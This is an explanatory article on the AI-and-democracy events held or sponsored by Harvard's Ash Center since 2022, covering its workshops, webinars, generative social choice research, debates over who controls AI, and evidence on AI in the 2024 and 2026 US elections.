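# The Harvard Ash Center's Events on AI and Democracy since 2022

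## What the Ash Center held and who organized it

The Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation is Harvard Kennedy School's center for research and teaching on democracy. It dates from 2003, according to *Harvard's hub for research and teaching on democracy*, its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. Its director is Archon Fung, a professor of citizenship and self-government. Since December 2022 the center has hosted or sponsored webinars, panels, conferences and closed workshops on how artificial intelligence may affect democratic government. The first took place one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code) to a mass public.

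Two groups within the center, the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation and the Nonviolent Action Lab, did most of the organizing, along with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who is now a non-resident senior fellow there.

### The groups and their leaders

The Allen Lab is named after its director, the political philosopher Danielle Allen. She was director by November 2023, when The Harvard Crimson (2023) covered a talk she gave on repairing American democracy. Besides AI, the lab works on civic education, political economy and digital tools for local government. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page describes democracy as a standard for judging all public policy, not as a separate policy field. Sarah Hubbard is the lab's associate director for technology and democracy.

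Many of the lab's AI events came from GETTING-Plurality, a research network whose name is short for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality". Plurality here is the view of the economist Glen Weyl and the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang that technology should help diverse groups cooperate across their differences. The network began at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, which Allen directed at the time. In an undated notice, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the center gave the network two tasks, to govern new technology in a way that serves democracy and to use new technology to govern better. Weyl and Schneier were among the first members, and Microsoft Research, where Weyl works, was among the partners.

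The network had launched by 3 April 2023, when the Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *News of the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* (2023) listed the launch among the ethics center's recent activities. Eric Beerbohm succeeded Allen as the center's director on 1 July, according to its *2022-2023 Annual Report*. The network probably followed her to the Ash Center between then and 7 November 2023, when it hosted a summit as part of the Allen Lab. It still belongs to the lab. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab* technology page lists Allen, Hubbard and the political scientist Allison Stanger, who was co-director from February 2024 to January 2026, as the network's leaders.

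Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard professor who studies civil resistance, directs the Nonviolent Action Lab. Its researchers study how protest and other nonviolent action can win or defend democratic rights, and why that has become harder. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, mass movements for democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. The lab's AI and Democracy Movements Project examines how AI affects the strategy, operations and results of such movements.

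### IWORD, the closed workshop

Schneier organized the International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD) at Harvard Kennedy School on 7–8 December 2022 with Judith Donath, Henry Farrell, Beth Noveck, Ada Palmer and Jamie Susskind. IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2022* lists the sponsors as the Ash Center, the Kennedy School's Belfer Center and the Ford Foundation. Schneier organized the next workshop alone, on 12–13 December 2023, and the Knight Foundation replaced Ford as a sponsor alongside the two Harvard centers, according to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2023*. The 2024 workshop moved to Johns Hopkins in Washington.

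Participants came by invitation. Schneier asked them to pretend they were founding a new country, with no precedent to follow and no interests of their own to protect. One of his opening questions was whether a country would still need representatives if an AI system could find the best balance of every voter's preferences.

Schneier (2024), in *Second Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy*, explained that he took the workshop's rigid format from another workshop, on security and human behavior. Each day has four 90-minute panels. Six people speak on each panel for ten minutes each, leaving half an hour for discussion. Everyone who attends must speak, so attendance over the two days is limited to 48. Schneier considered one day too small, because 24 people are not a critical mass, and three days too long. He thought ten minutes was too short for anyone to lapse into jargon.

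The event page for 2022 gave a limit of 40 people, but a week after the event Schneier put the number at 48 in *Recreating Democracy*. The notes he published with that post cover 44 talks.

AI was a main subject of nine of those 44 talks. All six speakers on the last panel of the first day discussed it. Saffron Huang, a computer scientist, said generative AI depends on a digital commons that includes Wikipedia and open-source code. She reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT that Monday because plausible but wrong answers were overwhelming its moderators. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal theorist, imagined an accurate AI adviser on climate policy called Big Green. She said a society could refuse to use it for collective choices, put its advice under democratic oversight, or build it with democratic endorsement from the start. She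 thought the public was owed something closer to a legal justification than to an explanation of how such a system worked.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, saying that both help the owners of capital escape accountability for their decisions. He saw no technical or legal safeguard against this. Divya Siddarth, who was launching the Collective Intelligence Project with Huang, wanted power-sharing built into the technical layers of AI as well as into institutions. She gave the example of a kidney-matching algorithm that had taken years of consultation with the people it affected, but doubted that anyone could govern every algorithm that way. Donath spoke about deception, and the theorist Benjamin Bratton spoke about how AI might change what democracy means.

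Outside that panel, Schneier warned that AI could learn to find loopholes in laws and tax codes, and Zachary Stein feared a generation of children raised by AI tutors. The publisher Tim O'Reilly called AI a means of organizing collective intelligence that the market currently steers toward corporate profit. In the sharpest exchange of the two days, the philosopher Rob Reich objected to him that democracy has no central goal to optimize, because its job is to manage disagreement about goals. O'Reilly agreed that goals are plural but said systems can be designed around several competing objectives. That leaves open who chooses the objectives. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig raised a related complaint on the AI panel, asking what power would steer any of these tools away from whatever suited the business model.

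Some participants thought the discussion focused too much on AI. The event was about reimagining democracy, and the note-takers asked, "Why are we talking so much about AI?" They added that AI learns from past patterns and is therefore conservative by definition. Gideon Lichfield, a journalist, guessed that the room shared one set of progressive values and asked for more conservative and international voices. His remark suggests that the notes may not represent wider opinion on AI and democracy, since they record conversations among invited people, many of whom already knew one another.

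By December 2023, the published summaries had a separate heading for AI. Schneier listed ten roles AI could play in democracy, including moderator, lawmaker and propagandist. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, named six uses for it in citizens' assemblies, including translation, fact-checking and summarizing. These assemblies are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on policy. Deb Roy wanted a human always in a supervisory role. Paul Gölz described an experiment with chatbots in which 75% of participants felt perfectly represented by the statements it identified and another 18% felt mostly represented, but the one-line summary doesn't give enough detail to judge the result.

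### Webinars with MIT and the November 2023 summit

GETTING-Plurality also worked with Connection Science, an MIT initiative led by the computational scientist Sandy Pentland, to run an online series for outsiders. According to the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* announcement, the series aimed to give policymakers and students up-to-date knowledge of how AI affects society and democracy, so that they could better shape public policy.

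The session on public policy fits that aim closely. The Ash Center's *Introduction to AI and Public Policy* page lists Allen on AI and democracy, Pentland on a framework for regulators, Shayne Longpre of MIT with a primer on large language models, and Gabriele Mazzini of the European Commission on the EU's AI Act. The Ash Center also held sessions on global policy (*Advancements in Global AI Policy*) and privacy (*AI and the Future of Privacy*). The speakers on privacy were Schneier, the MIT doctoral student Tobin South, and Sarah Roth-Gaudette of the campaign group Fight for the Future. At the elections session, Allen, Pentland and Nate Persily, a Stanford scholar of election law, gave short talks and took audience questions within an hour. An early version of the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page also lists a webinar on crime and hostile uses of AI, with Schneier on hackers and a speaker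 from the bank HSBC on financial crime.

On 7 November 2023 the network held its Summit on AI and Democracy, a day of lightning talks and breakout groups. The Ash Center's *Summit on AI and Democracy* page lists the topics as how AI helps or threatens democracy, how to govern AI, how to bring democratic input into its development, and new tools for democracy, plurality and collective intelligence. It names 25 presenters, including Harvard faculty such as Fung and Jonathan Zittrain, Microsoft staff, and the Australian philosopher Seth Lazar. Six of them had spoken at IWORD 2022, and at least seven spoke at IWORD 2023 five weeks later. Because the early events drew repeatedly on the same circle of people, agreement across those events is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

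### Events from 2024 to 2026

Later events had a wider range of speakers. A 2024 version of the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page lists a panel with Tang and Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer, and a Conference on the Political Economy of AI. In 2025 the center's After Neoliberalism conference had a technology panel with Weyl, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI and Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Harvard Magazine reported on it in *At Harvard, AI Meets "Post-Neoliberalism"*.

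Other groups organized some events that involved the center's people or money. Allen and Noveck led a series for InnovateUS, which trains public servants. It opened in September 2025 with *Why Public Engagement?* and closed in December with *Deliberating with the Public*, where Tang joined them. Students at the Kennedy School held a symposium with the Harvard STS Program, which studies science, technology and society. The event program, *AI & Democracy Symposium* (2024), credits the Ash Center with support.

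The Nonviolent Action Lab held workshops for researchers and activists. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Nonviolent Action Lab* (2025) lists a summary report on the first workshop, and a 2026 version of the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page has a report on another, from December 2025.

The table gives the main events. Where it has only a year, the order of entries on the Ash Center's pages usually supplies it.

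| Date | Event | Organizer | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 Dec 2022 | IWORD 2022 | Schneier and five others | Closed workshop | Notes by speaker, from Schneier |
| 2023 | Introduction to AI and Public Policy | GETTING-Plurality and MIT Connection Science | Webinar | Ash Center video |
| 2023 | The Dark Side of AI | Ash Center | Webinar | Ash Center video |
| 7 Nov 2023 | Summit on AI and Democracy | GETTING-Plurality | Talks and breakout groups | Topics, speaker list and photos from the Ash Center |
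| 12–13 Dec 2023 | IWORD 2023 | Schneier | Closed workshop | Summaries by speaker, from Schneier; essays |
| 2024 | AI and the 2024 Elections | GETTING-Plurality and MIT Connection Science | Webinar | Video and feature article |
| 30 Apr 2024 | AI & Democracy Symposium | Student caucus and Harvard STS Program | Student symposium | Program only |
| 2024 | Conference on the Political Economy of AI | GETTING-Plurality | Conference | Ash Center article and podcasts; essays |
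| 2024 | Building a Digital Democracy | Ash Center | Panel | Ash Center video |
| 2024 | The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections | Allen Lab | Webinar | Ash Center entry |
| 2024 or 2025 | The Tech Coup, with Marietje Schaake | Ash Center | Online book talk | Ash Center video |
| By Apr 2025 | First workshop on AI and democracy movements | Nonviolent Action Lab | Closed workshop | Summary report |
| 2025 | After Neoliberalism | Ash Center | Conference | Videos; Harvard Magazine report |
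| 11 Sept–18 Dec 2025 | Democratic Engagement for the AI Era | InnovateUS, with Allen and Noveck | Online workshops | InnovateUS recordings |
| Dec 2025 | Convening on AI for democracy movements | Nonviolent Action Lab | Closed workshop | Summary report from the Ash Center |
| 11 Mar 2026 | Discussion of AI and democratic movements | Held at the Ash Center | Participatory discussion | Listing only |
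| No date given | Advancements in Global AI Policy | GETTING-Plurality and MIT Connection Science | Webinar | Ash Center video |
| No date given | AI and the Future of Privacy | GETTING-Plurality and MIT Connection Science | Webinar | Ash Center video |

The March 2026 discussion is the latest AI event with a firm date. Harvard Kennedy School advertised it as a debate on AI in quasi-authoritarian states and in existing democracies, with Jie (Jason) Lian of the Nonviolent Action Lab among the presenters. There is little evidence about events in autumn 2026. In late November the Ash Center home page listed three upcoming events, on Hong Kong, the electoral power of public employees and Venezuela. The AI work on the page was a written field report by Hillary Lehr, a fellow of the Allen Lab, on how campaigns and voters were using AI in the midterm elections. The list of events is too short to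 rule out an AI event earlier in the season.

### Who could attend, and what a reader can check

Anyone could register for the webinars the Ash Center held with MIT, and the center posted videos afterwards. Readers can check a summary of what Persily or Allen argued against the recording, which includes the answers to questions.

Other talks admitted only people with a Harvard ID but were streamed live on YouTube. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders presented their book *Rewiring Democracy* this way, according to the Ash Center's *In-Person Book Talk* announcement. The public could still watch these talks online, and a reader can check a recording just as with an open webinar.

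Closed workshops are harder to check. The IWORD notes name each speaker, so a reader can see that Chiang made the McKinsey comparison and Reich objected to optimization. But the notes are condensed, and some lines break off mid-sentence, so they are far better evidence of someone's position than of their exact words. The Nonviolent Action Lab's summaries do not attribute views to individuals. That protects activists who may face reprisals at home, but readers cannot tell whether a recommendation came from one participant or from most of the room, or who disagreed. For the November 2023 summit, the topics and speaker list show who took part and what the organizers wanted discussed, but not what anyone argued.

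## Better tools for self-government or a change in who controls AI

Speakers at the Ash Center's events disagreed about where to start making AI serve democracy. Weyl, Tang and Allen argued that people can design technology to help citizens govern themselves. Others, including the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and the economist Daron Acemoglu, looked first at who controls the data, labor, energy and capital behind AI, because they expected those people to decide whom it serves. Some speakers, especially Allen, held parts of both views.

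### Technology for cooperation and shared power

In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang reject both techno-libertarianism, which would leave technology to individuals and markets, and centralized governance of AI, and place their view between the two. They draw on Taiwan, where Tang was the first digital minister and the word for "digital" also means "plural". In the preface, they concede that the internet has connected distant people but also drawn them into polarized groups.

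Weyl discussed three chapters at an online GETTING-Plurality workshop, with Pentland as commentator. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* announcement lists the reading and the format but doesn't report what was said, so the argument described here comes from the book.

Allen reaches a similar view from political philosophy. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that technology ought to advance human flourishing. They argue that flourishing requires autonomy, which includes negative liberties, such as protection of one's person, property and conscience, and positive liberties, such as voting and running for office. Because everyone lives under rules that society makes, people are autonomous only if they can help shape those rules, which requires democracy. They also need the material means to do so, which requires an economy where workers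 share more power with the holders of capital. Allen calls this theory power-sharing liberalism.

On this basis Allen and colleagues found existing regulation too narrow, since it mostly protects negative liberties. They credited the EU's AI Act with a thorough list of risky uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. But they said the act often misses harms from building AI, including poor labor conditions and damage to the climate, and has no strategy for new harms from more powerful systems. They also argued that governments could both tackle present harms and prepare for catastrophe. They saw this as a problem of organization, which governments could solve by leaving present harms to existing agencies and having a new body track new capabilities.

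Rob Reich commented on the paper when Allen presented it. His objection at IWORD 2022, that democracy exists to manage disagreement about goals, could apply to any framework that starts from a single purpose. Allen has a partial answer, because she counts taking part in government as part of flourishing. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — “A Roadmap for Governing AI”* page has a video of the session but does not summarize Reich's comments.

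At a public forum with Megan Smith on 26 September 2024, Tang said trust in Taiwan's government had risen dramatically over a decade, partly because officials worked "with the people" instead of for them, using methods that bring out differences and then find common ground. Smith said officials who try new methods need "air cover", meaning support from senior leaders, as she had from President Obama. The Harvard Crimson's *Former U.S. Tech Officer, Taiwanese Minister Talk Technology And Democracy at IOP* reports both remarks. The Ash Center's *Building a Digital Democracy with Audrey Tang and Megan Smith* adds that Taiwan's government committed to considering the winning idea from a national hackathon as an infrastructure investment. Neither account has data that would separate the effect of these methods on trust from other causes.

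Allen and Noveck turned the same ideas into training for public servants in late 2025. InnovateUS's *Reboot Democracy* lists 11 workshops. Speakers included a New Jersey forester on handling public comments and a Bowling Green planning official on using AI to listen to residents. InnovateUS advertised the last workshop, with Tang, as a close look at AI-supported deliberation in California and at vTaiwan, a platform for national discussion of issues such as the regulation of Uber.

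### How generative social choice works

Polis, an online system that Taiwan has used in national policymaking, lets participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software highlights statements that capture the main viewpoints, but it can only choose among those that participants wrote. Ariel Procaccia, a Harvard computer scientist, has worked on a method without that limit. He presented it at a GETTING-Plurality workshop, with Siddarth as commentator and Hitzig as moderator, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality — “Generative Social Choice”* announcement. The announcement does not cover the discussion, but the paper explains the method in full.

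*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model to predict how a person would rate a statement they have never seen, based on what they have written about the subject. The model also drafts new statements that a group of a given size should rate highly. A selection rule then determines how many people each statement represents.

Suppose 100 people have written about closing a city's main street to cars. Sixty want to close it, 40 do not, and each side rejects everything the other side would say. The organizers want five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people.

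1. The model looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating. This is the statement that wins the strongest support from some group of 20.
2. The procedure assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, and sets those people aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, then 40, then 20.

Three of the five statements will favor closing the street and two will oppose it.

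Fish and colleagues call their standard of fairness balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The set of statements fails the standard if at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statements below it.

Under an older standard, one statement for closing the street and four against would pass, because all 60 supporters could point to the same statement. The new standard lets only 20 of them do so. The other 40 are left with statements they reject, and 40 people are enough to demand another statement in favor. A group of 15 would be too small to demand one, however strongly its members feel.

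Fish and colleagues proved that the procedure always meets this standard if the model does both jobs perfectly. In practice, predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from people's real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and they put 86.7% of pairs of different ratings in the right order. The model was also poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used a separate clustering technique to form groups, had the model draft a statement for each group, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings.

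*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only AI method so far with a verifiable guarantee of representation, but that guarantee assumed a perfect model. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) called the first implementation "largely a proof of concept" and proved a weaker guarantee that allows for errors and loosens gradually as they grow.

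### What the trials found

The first trial was the chatbot experiment that Gölz described at IWORD 2023. The researchers asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users and produced five statements from the answers. They then asked another 100 people how well the statements captured their opinions. The figures Gölz reported came from this second group.

A later version of the paper reports a harder test, on abortion, conducted on 8–9 August 2024. The researchers recruited 100 US residents online and matched the sample to the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants explained their views in their own words and rated five example statements. The method then produced three statements in favor of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o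 all the written answers and asked it for five representative statements.

A new sample of 100 people rated how well each of the ten statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement within each set.

| Result | Full method | Single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
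| People who rated it "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who rated it "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared claim to a statement from the other set | 5 | 9 |

The full method did slightly better on every measure. The researchers chose the matching that gave the highest average, so both columns show the statements at their best. In the last row, a group of 20 would have broken the fairness standard, and neither set had a group close to that size. An organizer who only wanted a good summary could have got most of the benefit from one request to the model. The stronger argument for the full method is that people can inspect and dispute its rule about who deserves a statement.

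The trial cannot show how the method would work for a binding decision. A set of five statements can include opposing views on abortion, but a legislature has to choose one law. People who feel that a statement describes their views well may still reject a decision that goes against them. Participants in the survey also had no reason to exaggerate their views, but organized groups would have one if the result became policy.

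Fish and colleagues said the method would not be ready for high-stakes use until researchers had protected it against malicious input and studied the model's biases. As a safeguard, they suggested letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's. Organizers would adopt the AI's set only if the votes on the human statements revealed no large group that the set had failed to represent.

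### Who owns the data, labor and capital

The Allen Lab's conference on the political economy of AI, on 8 May 2024, began with what goes into an AI system. Benkler argued that the way the industry extracts data favors monopolies and deepens the imbalance of power between managers and workers. Sharon Block, also of Harvard Law School, spoke about data labeling, which contractors often do abroad with little regulation or public scrutiny. She said the industry profits from a myth that its systems are "innovative" and "artificial" when they depend on old forms of exploitation. Noman Bashir of MIT discussed the carbon emissions and water use of large models, which are hard to measure.

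The economist Maximilian Kasy called for democratic control of the "means of prediction", by which he meant data, energy and labor. Three historians said that today's model of innovation, which depends heavily on investors' capital, is neither necessary nor permanent. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute joined a panel on industrial policy, monopoly and the power of Silicon Valley. The Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI* reports that Kak, Janet Haven and Julius Krein disagreed, but does not specify who held which view.

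Acemoglu made a related argument at After Neoliberalism, a two-day conference that opened on 11 December 2025. He said the people who control data increasingly shape social outcomes, including through surveillance and political manipulation, Harvard Magazine reported. *Work in the Age of AI*, student researcher Covit's account for the Allen Lab, reports that Acemoglu also warned that the concentration of data, computing power and decisions could create a new oligarchy. He wanted companies to build "pro-worker AI" that expands what workers can do instead of replacing them.

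Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said government had served capital at the expense of citizens, and that Meta profited from fraudulent advertising while tolerating serious harm to its users. The Editors' *Heritage Foundation Christian Touts “Tech-Free Sabbaths” at Harvard Conference*, a critical report by an attendee, says he argued that returns on capital are too high and quotes him on Mark Zuckerberg's fortune: "It's not his wealth, it's our wealth." In *After Neoliberalism*, an excerpt from his closing remarks, Benkler called for "significant socialization" of labor markets, credit, knowledge and infrastructure.

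### Speakers who disagreed

Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that technology companies add to the savings of millions of Americans. "Sixty percent of the population does own stock," she said. That figure is relevant to who profits from AI, though it doesn't show how unequal the holdings are. It is less relevant to Acemoglu's worry about control, since someone who holds Meta shares through a retirement fund has almost no say in what Meta builds.

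Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation objected to what she called the myth of moral neutrality. In her view, American policymakers set religious and ethical commitments aside, let companies build a technology, and consult ethicists afterwards. She wanted them to judge technologies by their moral and social effects as well as by what they make possible. Her position overlaps with Allen's first premise, although Waters called religion "the mother of ethics" and recommended tech-free sabbaths. Her objection also applies to proposals that rely only on changing who owns AI, because a cooperative or a government could build a harmful product too.

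Hitzig, then at OpenAI, said the digital world lacks "property-like institutions". If she left her coat in the room, everyone would know it was wrong to walk off with it, but data, images and identities circulate online without clear norms. Her point complicates calls to redistribute data, since society would first have to decide what owning it means. Allen and colleagues had noted a similar gap in 2024, writing that people keep no economic or governance rights over their data when companies scrape it to train models.

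At the May 2024 conference, two Massachusetts officials, economic development secretary Yvonne Hao and technology chief Jason Snyder, were more interested in public services, which they thought local governments could improve by using AI cautiously. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former official in the White House science office, warned about misuse and unintended consequences. A Harvard Kennedy School page on a discussion with Allen and her colleague Mark Fagan describes a failure in which a city chatbot told restaurant owners they could serve food that rodents had gnawed. Better services, such as faster permits, can help residents whoever owns the software, but they don't give residents more say over how government works.

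### Whether participation shifts power

Participation tools can shift power when someone with authority has promised to act on the results. For Taiwan's hackathon, the government made a modest promise to consider the winning idea. OpenAI helped fund the chatbot trial through a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI. The resulting statements included concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness, but the trial came with no promise to act on them, and its design did not oblige OpenAI to change its products.

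These tools also can't reach some of the people who produce the inputs. Even a well-run consultation in Massachusetts gives no say to the data labelers abroad whom Block described.

Allen does not think the tools are enough. In Gultasli's interview *Prof. Allen*, for the European Center for Populism Studies, she praised Polis and vTaiwan for strengthening human judgment. But when Gultasli asked which reforms would let governments regulate AI on constitutional principles, Allen put voting rights and the influence of money in politics first. She said regulations are easy to devise, and the problem is that power in the United States lies with people "in bed with tech companies". She also called for a new era of trust-busting, which is close to Stoller's position on monopoly, though she expects change to start with elections.

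In her interview, she also pointed to the EU's data protection law and AI Act as proof that democracies can regulate technology companies, even foreign, privately owned ones. This is evidence that control over AI does not depend on ownership alone.

Changing who owns AI would not automatically give citizens a say, either. Kasy asked for democratic control, but the public would need procedures to exercise it, and Tang and Procaccia offer such procedures. The two positions therefore depend on each other more than their proponents' emphasis suggests. The Ash Center's summaries of the forum and the two conferences cite no case that compares the same participation tool under different owners, so the debate still rests on argument rather than evidence.

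Both sides also relied on money from the interests under discussion. Microsoft helped fund the research behind Allen's roadmap. The Editors wrote that the Hewlett Foundation paid half a million dollars for After Neoliberalism, and that speakers there criticized private equity in a building named after a private equity investor. Such funding is a reason to look for tests by people with no stake in the result, though it does not make a finding wrong. Fish and colleagues published their survey responses so that others could check their work.

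### Public AI as a combination of the two

Nathan Sanders discussed public AI, meaning systems that public bodies build or run as an alternative to company products, on the last panel of the May 2024 conference, alongside Weyl and the Harvard economist Rebecca Henderson. Sanders has developed the idea with Schneier in a series of essays. Public AI would change who owns some AI systems without requiring governments to take over existing companies. Because officials answer to voters, citizens could use participation tools to influence how those systems work.

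Allen and colleagues cited Schneier and Sanders in support of a narrower proposal. They wanted the US Department of Energy to invest in computing power independent of the private sector, so that government agencies would have enough to run their own evaluations of AI systems. They also wanted public investment in uses of AI that markets neglect, but said the public sector should not take over markets.

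Cost is an obvious objection. Allen and colleagues accepted that public computing power would require significant public funds, and a public body that trained its own models would need much more money. It would also need electricity, water and labeled data, so the harms that Bashir and Block described would continue unless it obtained them differently.

Other objections concern government itself. Fields-Meyer's warning about misuse applies more strongly to state-owned systems. According to the Ash Center's *VIDEOS* page for the After Neoliberalism conference, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith warned about the concentration of power in the executive branch, and Jennifer Pahlka, who works on government reform, spoke of "a crisis of state capacity". Neither was responding to Sanders, but a government that struggles to run its current services may also struggle to run an AI model.

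The hardest objection to public AI follows from Allen's own account of American politics. If people close to the technology companies already hold power in government, they could also decide who builds public AI and what it is for. Public ownership would then do little for citizens until the electoral reforms she puts first succeeded.

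## Whether AI harms or helps elections and protest movements

Allen's belief that political change has to start with elections also shaped the advice on AI she gave in May 2024, at GETTING-Plurality's elections webinar with MIT. Nate Persily and Sandy Pentland also spoke at the webinar. At least 64 countries, with about 49% of the world's population, were due to vote that year.

### Forecasts at the 2024 elections webinar

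According to the Ash Center, Allen said the capacity to produce false content "absolutely swamps the capacity of fact checkers". She wanted people to identify trusted sources early, presume that media is fictitious, and get more education in digital skills. She also expected campaigns to use AI to discourage people from voting, and proposed changing the electoral system in response. If everyone is expected to vote, a campaign gains less by discouraging turnout. Under ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference, so candidates have a reason not to alienate a rival's supporters.

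Persily was more worried about the public's reaction. "AI panic is itself a democracy problem," he said. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) were rare, but he thought media coverage could magnify them until people stopped trusting authentic material. He accepted that AI made election infrastructure more vulnerable, but he thought democracy's troubles had more to do with social causes than with technology. He also thought AI mostly helps good and bad actors pursue the goals they already had.

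Allen's advice to presume that media is fictitious could worsen the problem Persily raised. A voter who follows it will reject some fakes but also find it easier to dismiss a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct.

Pentland focused on identity. He and Allen pointed to Taiwan, where people can stay anonymous on digital media while a system verifies that they are human. Pentland said cryptocurrency exchanges already require identification and keep it confidential, and that media companies could do the same with infrastructure that mostly exists. Taiwan is still experimenting with such methods, according to the Ash Center's description of a case study by Yen-Lin Huang, a policy fellow at the Allen Lab. Verification would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but it would not stop real people from lying. If a government could use it to trace criminals, it could also use it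 to trace critics.

### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Allen, Persily and Schneier revisited the forecasts in a second webinar late in 2024 and agreed that most of the fears had not come true, according to the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024). Persily said that most of the AI images that spread widely were satire. As he had feared, several politicians had dismissed unflattering but real events as AI-generated. Anthropic and OpenAI had sent users with political questions to authoritative sources such as the Associated Press, which was close to Allen's first proposal. Allen still thought the combined effects of AI might change politics in ways nobody could yet predict, though that claim is too open-ended to test with one election.

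Allen and Persily were judging their own predictions, but an outside assessment, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), also concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay, who wrote it, thought politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. Their main explanation is that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates. These experiments are a good reason to doubt that AI ads will swing elections, but they did not test AI ads.

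The 2026 US midterms came closer to a test, because campaigns used far more AI content. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that by 4 September researchers had found at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May, with spending of just under $80 million. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting in October that Republican campaigns and their allies had produced more than 80% of such ads.

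Sanders and Schneier had expected this imbalance, predicting in Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) that one side, probably the Republicans, would be the main user of AI and might gain a systematic advantage. Republicans did become the main users of AI in advertising, but any advantage is harder to find, since they suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, noted that the Democrat James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates. His victory is weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows how he would have done without the deepfakes. Less visible uses of AI may also have mattered. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) draws a comparison with 2016, when the extent of the Trump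 campaign's digital advertising became clear only afterwards.

In a Utah Valley University study reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, however, deepfakes scored at least as high as real videos for credibility. That is compatible with Simon and Altay's view, since a deepfake can be as persuasive as a real ad and still change few votes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said a fake can leave viewers with negative feelings about a politician even when they know it is fake. Persily told Axios that his main worry was still that bad actors would dismiss real material as fake.

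Chatbots may affect elections differently, because voters ask them questions. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. It also describes tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that answers on when, where and how to vote were generally accurate about 92–95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish.

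In a harder test, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots to agree. The center's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and the chatbots were poor at recognizing AI-generated images, even their own. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late October, in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, that the weakness remained.

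Overall, Persily's forecast has held up better than Allen's warning about volume. Campaigns produced much more synthetic content, but there is little sign that it decided races. Allen's advice on trusted sources still looks sound, since voters can't rely on a chatbot to tell them whether a picture is real. The midterm evidence doesn't test her electoral reforms or Pentland's identity system.

### AI tools for campaigns and lawmakers

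Schneier asked the people who build political AI tools about their effects on power at an Ash Center panel, probably in 2025. Guterman, in *AI on the Ballot*, describes the three products:

- DonorAtlas helps political fundraisers find and research donors. Jordan Berger, its co-founder, said it had created 20 million donor profiles and compared it to having 1,000 researchers.
- Quiller drafts fundraising emails, op-eds and volunteer scripts in a candidate's style. Hillary Lehr, then its chief executive, said it did so in a fraction of the usual time.
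- Legislaide helps local governments research and draft laws. Roger Lin, its founder, said it had cut the work on a single piece of legislation from between three and six months to days.

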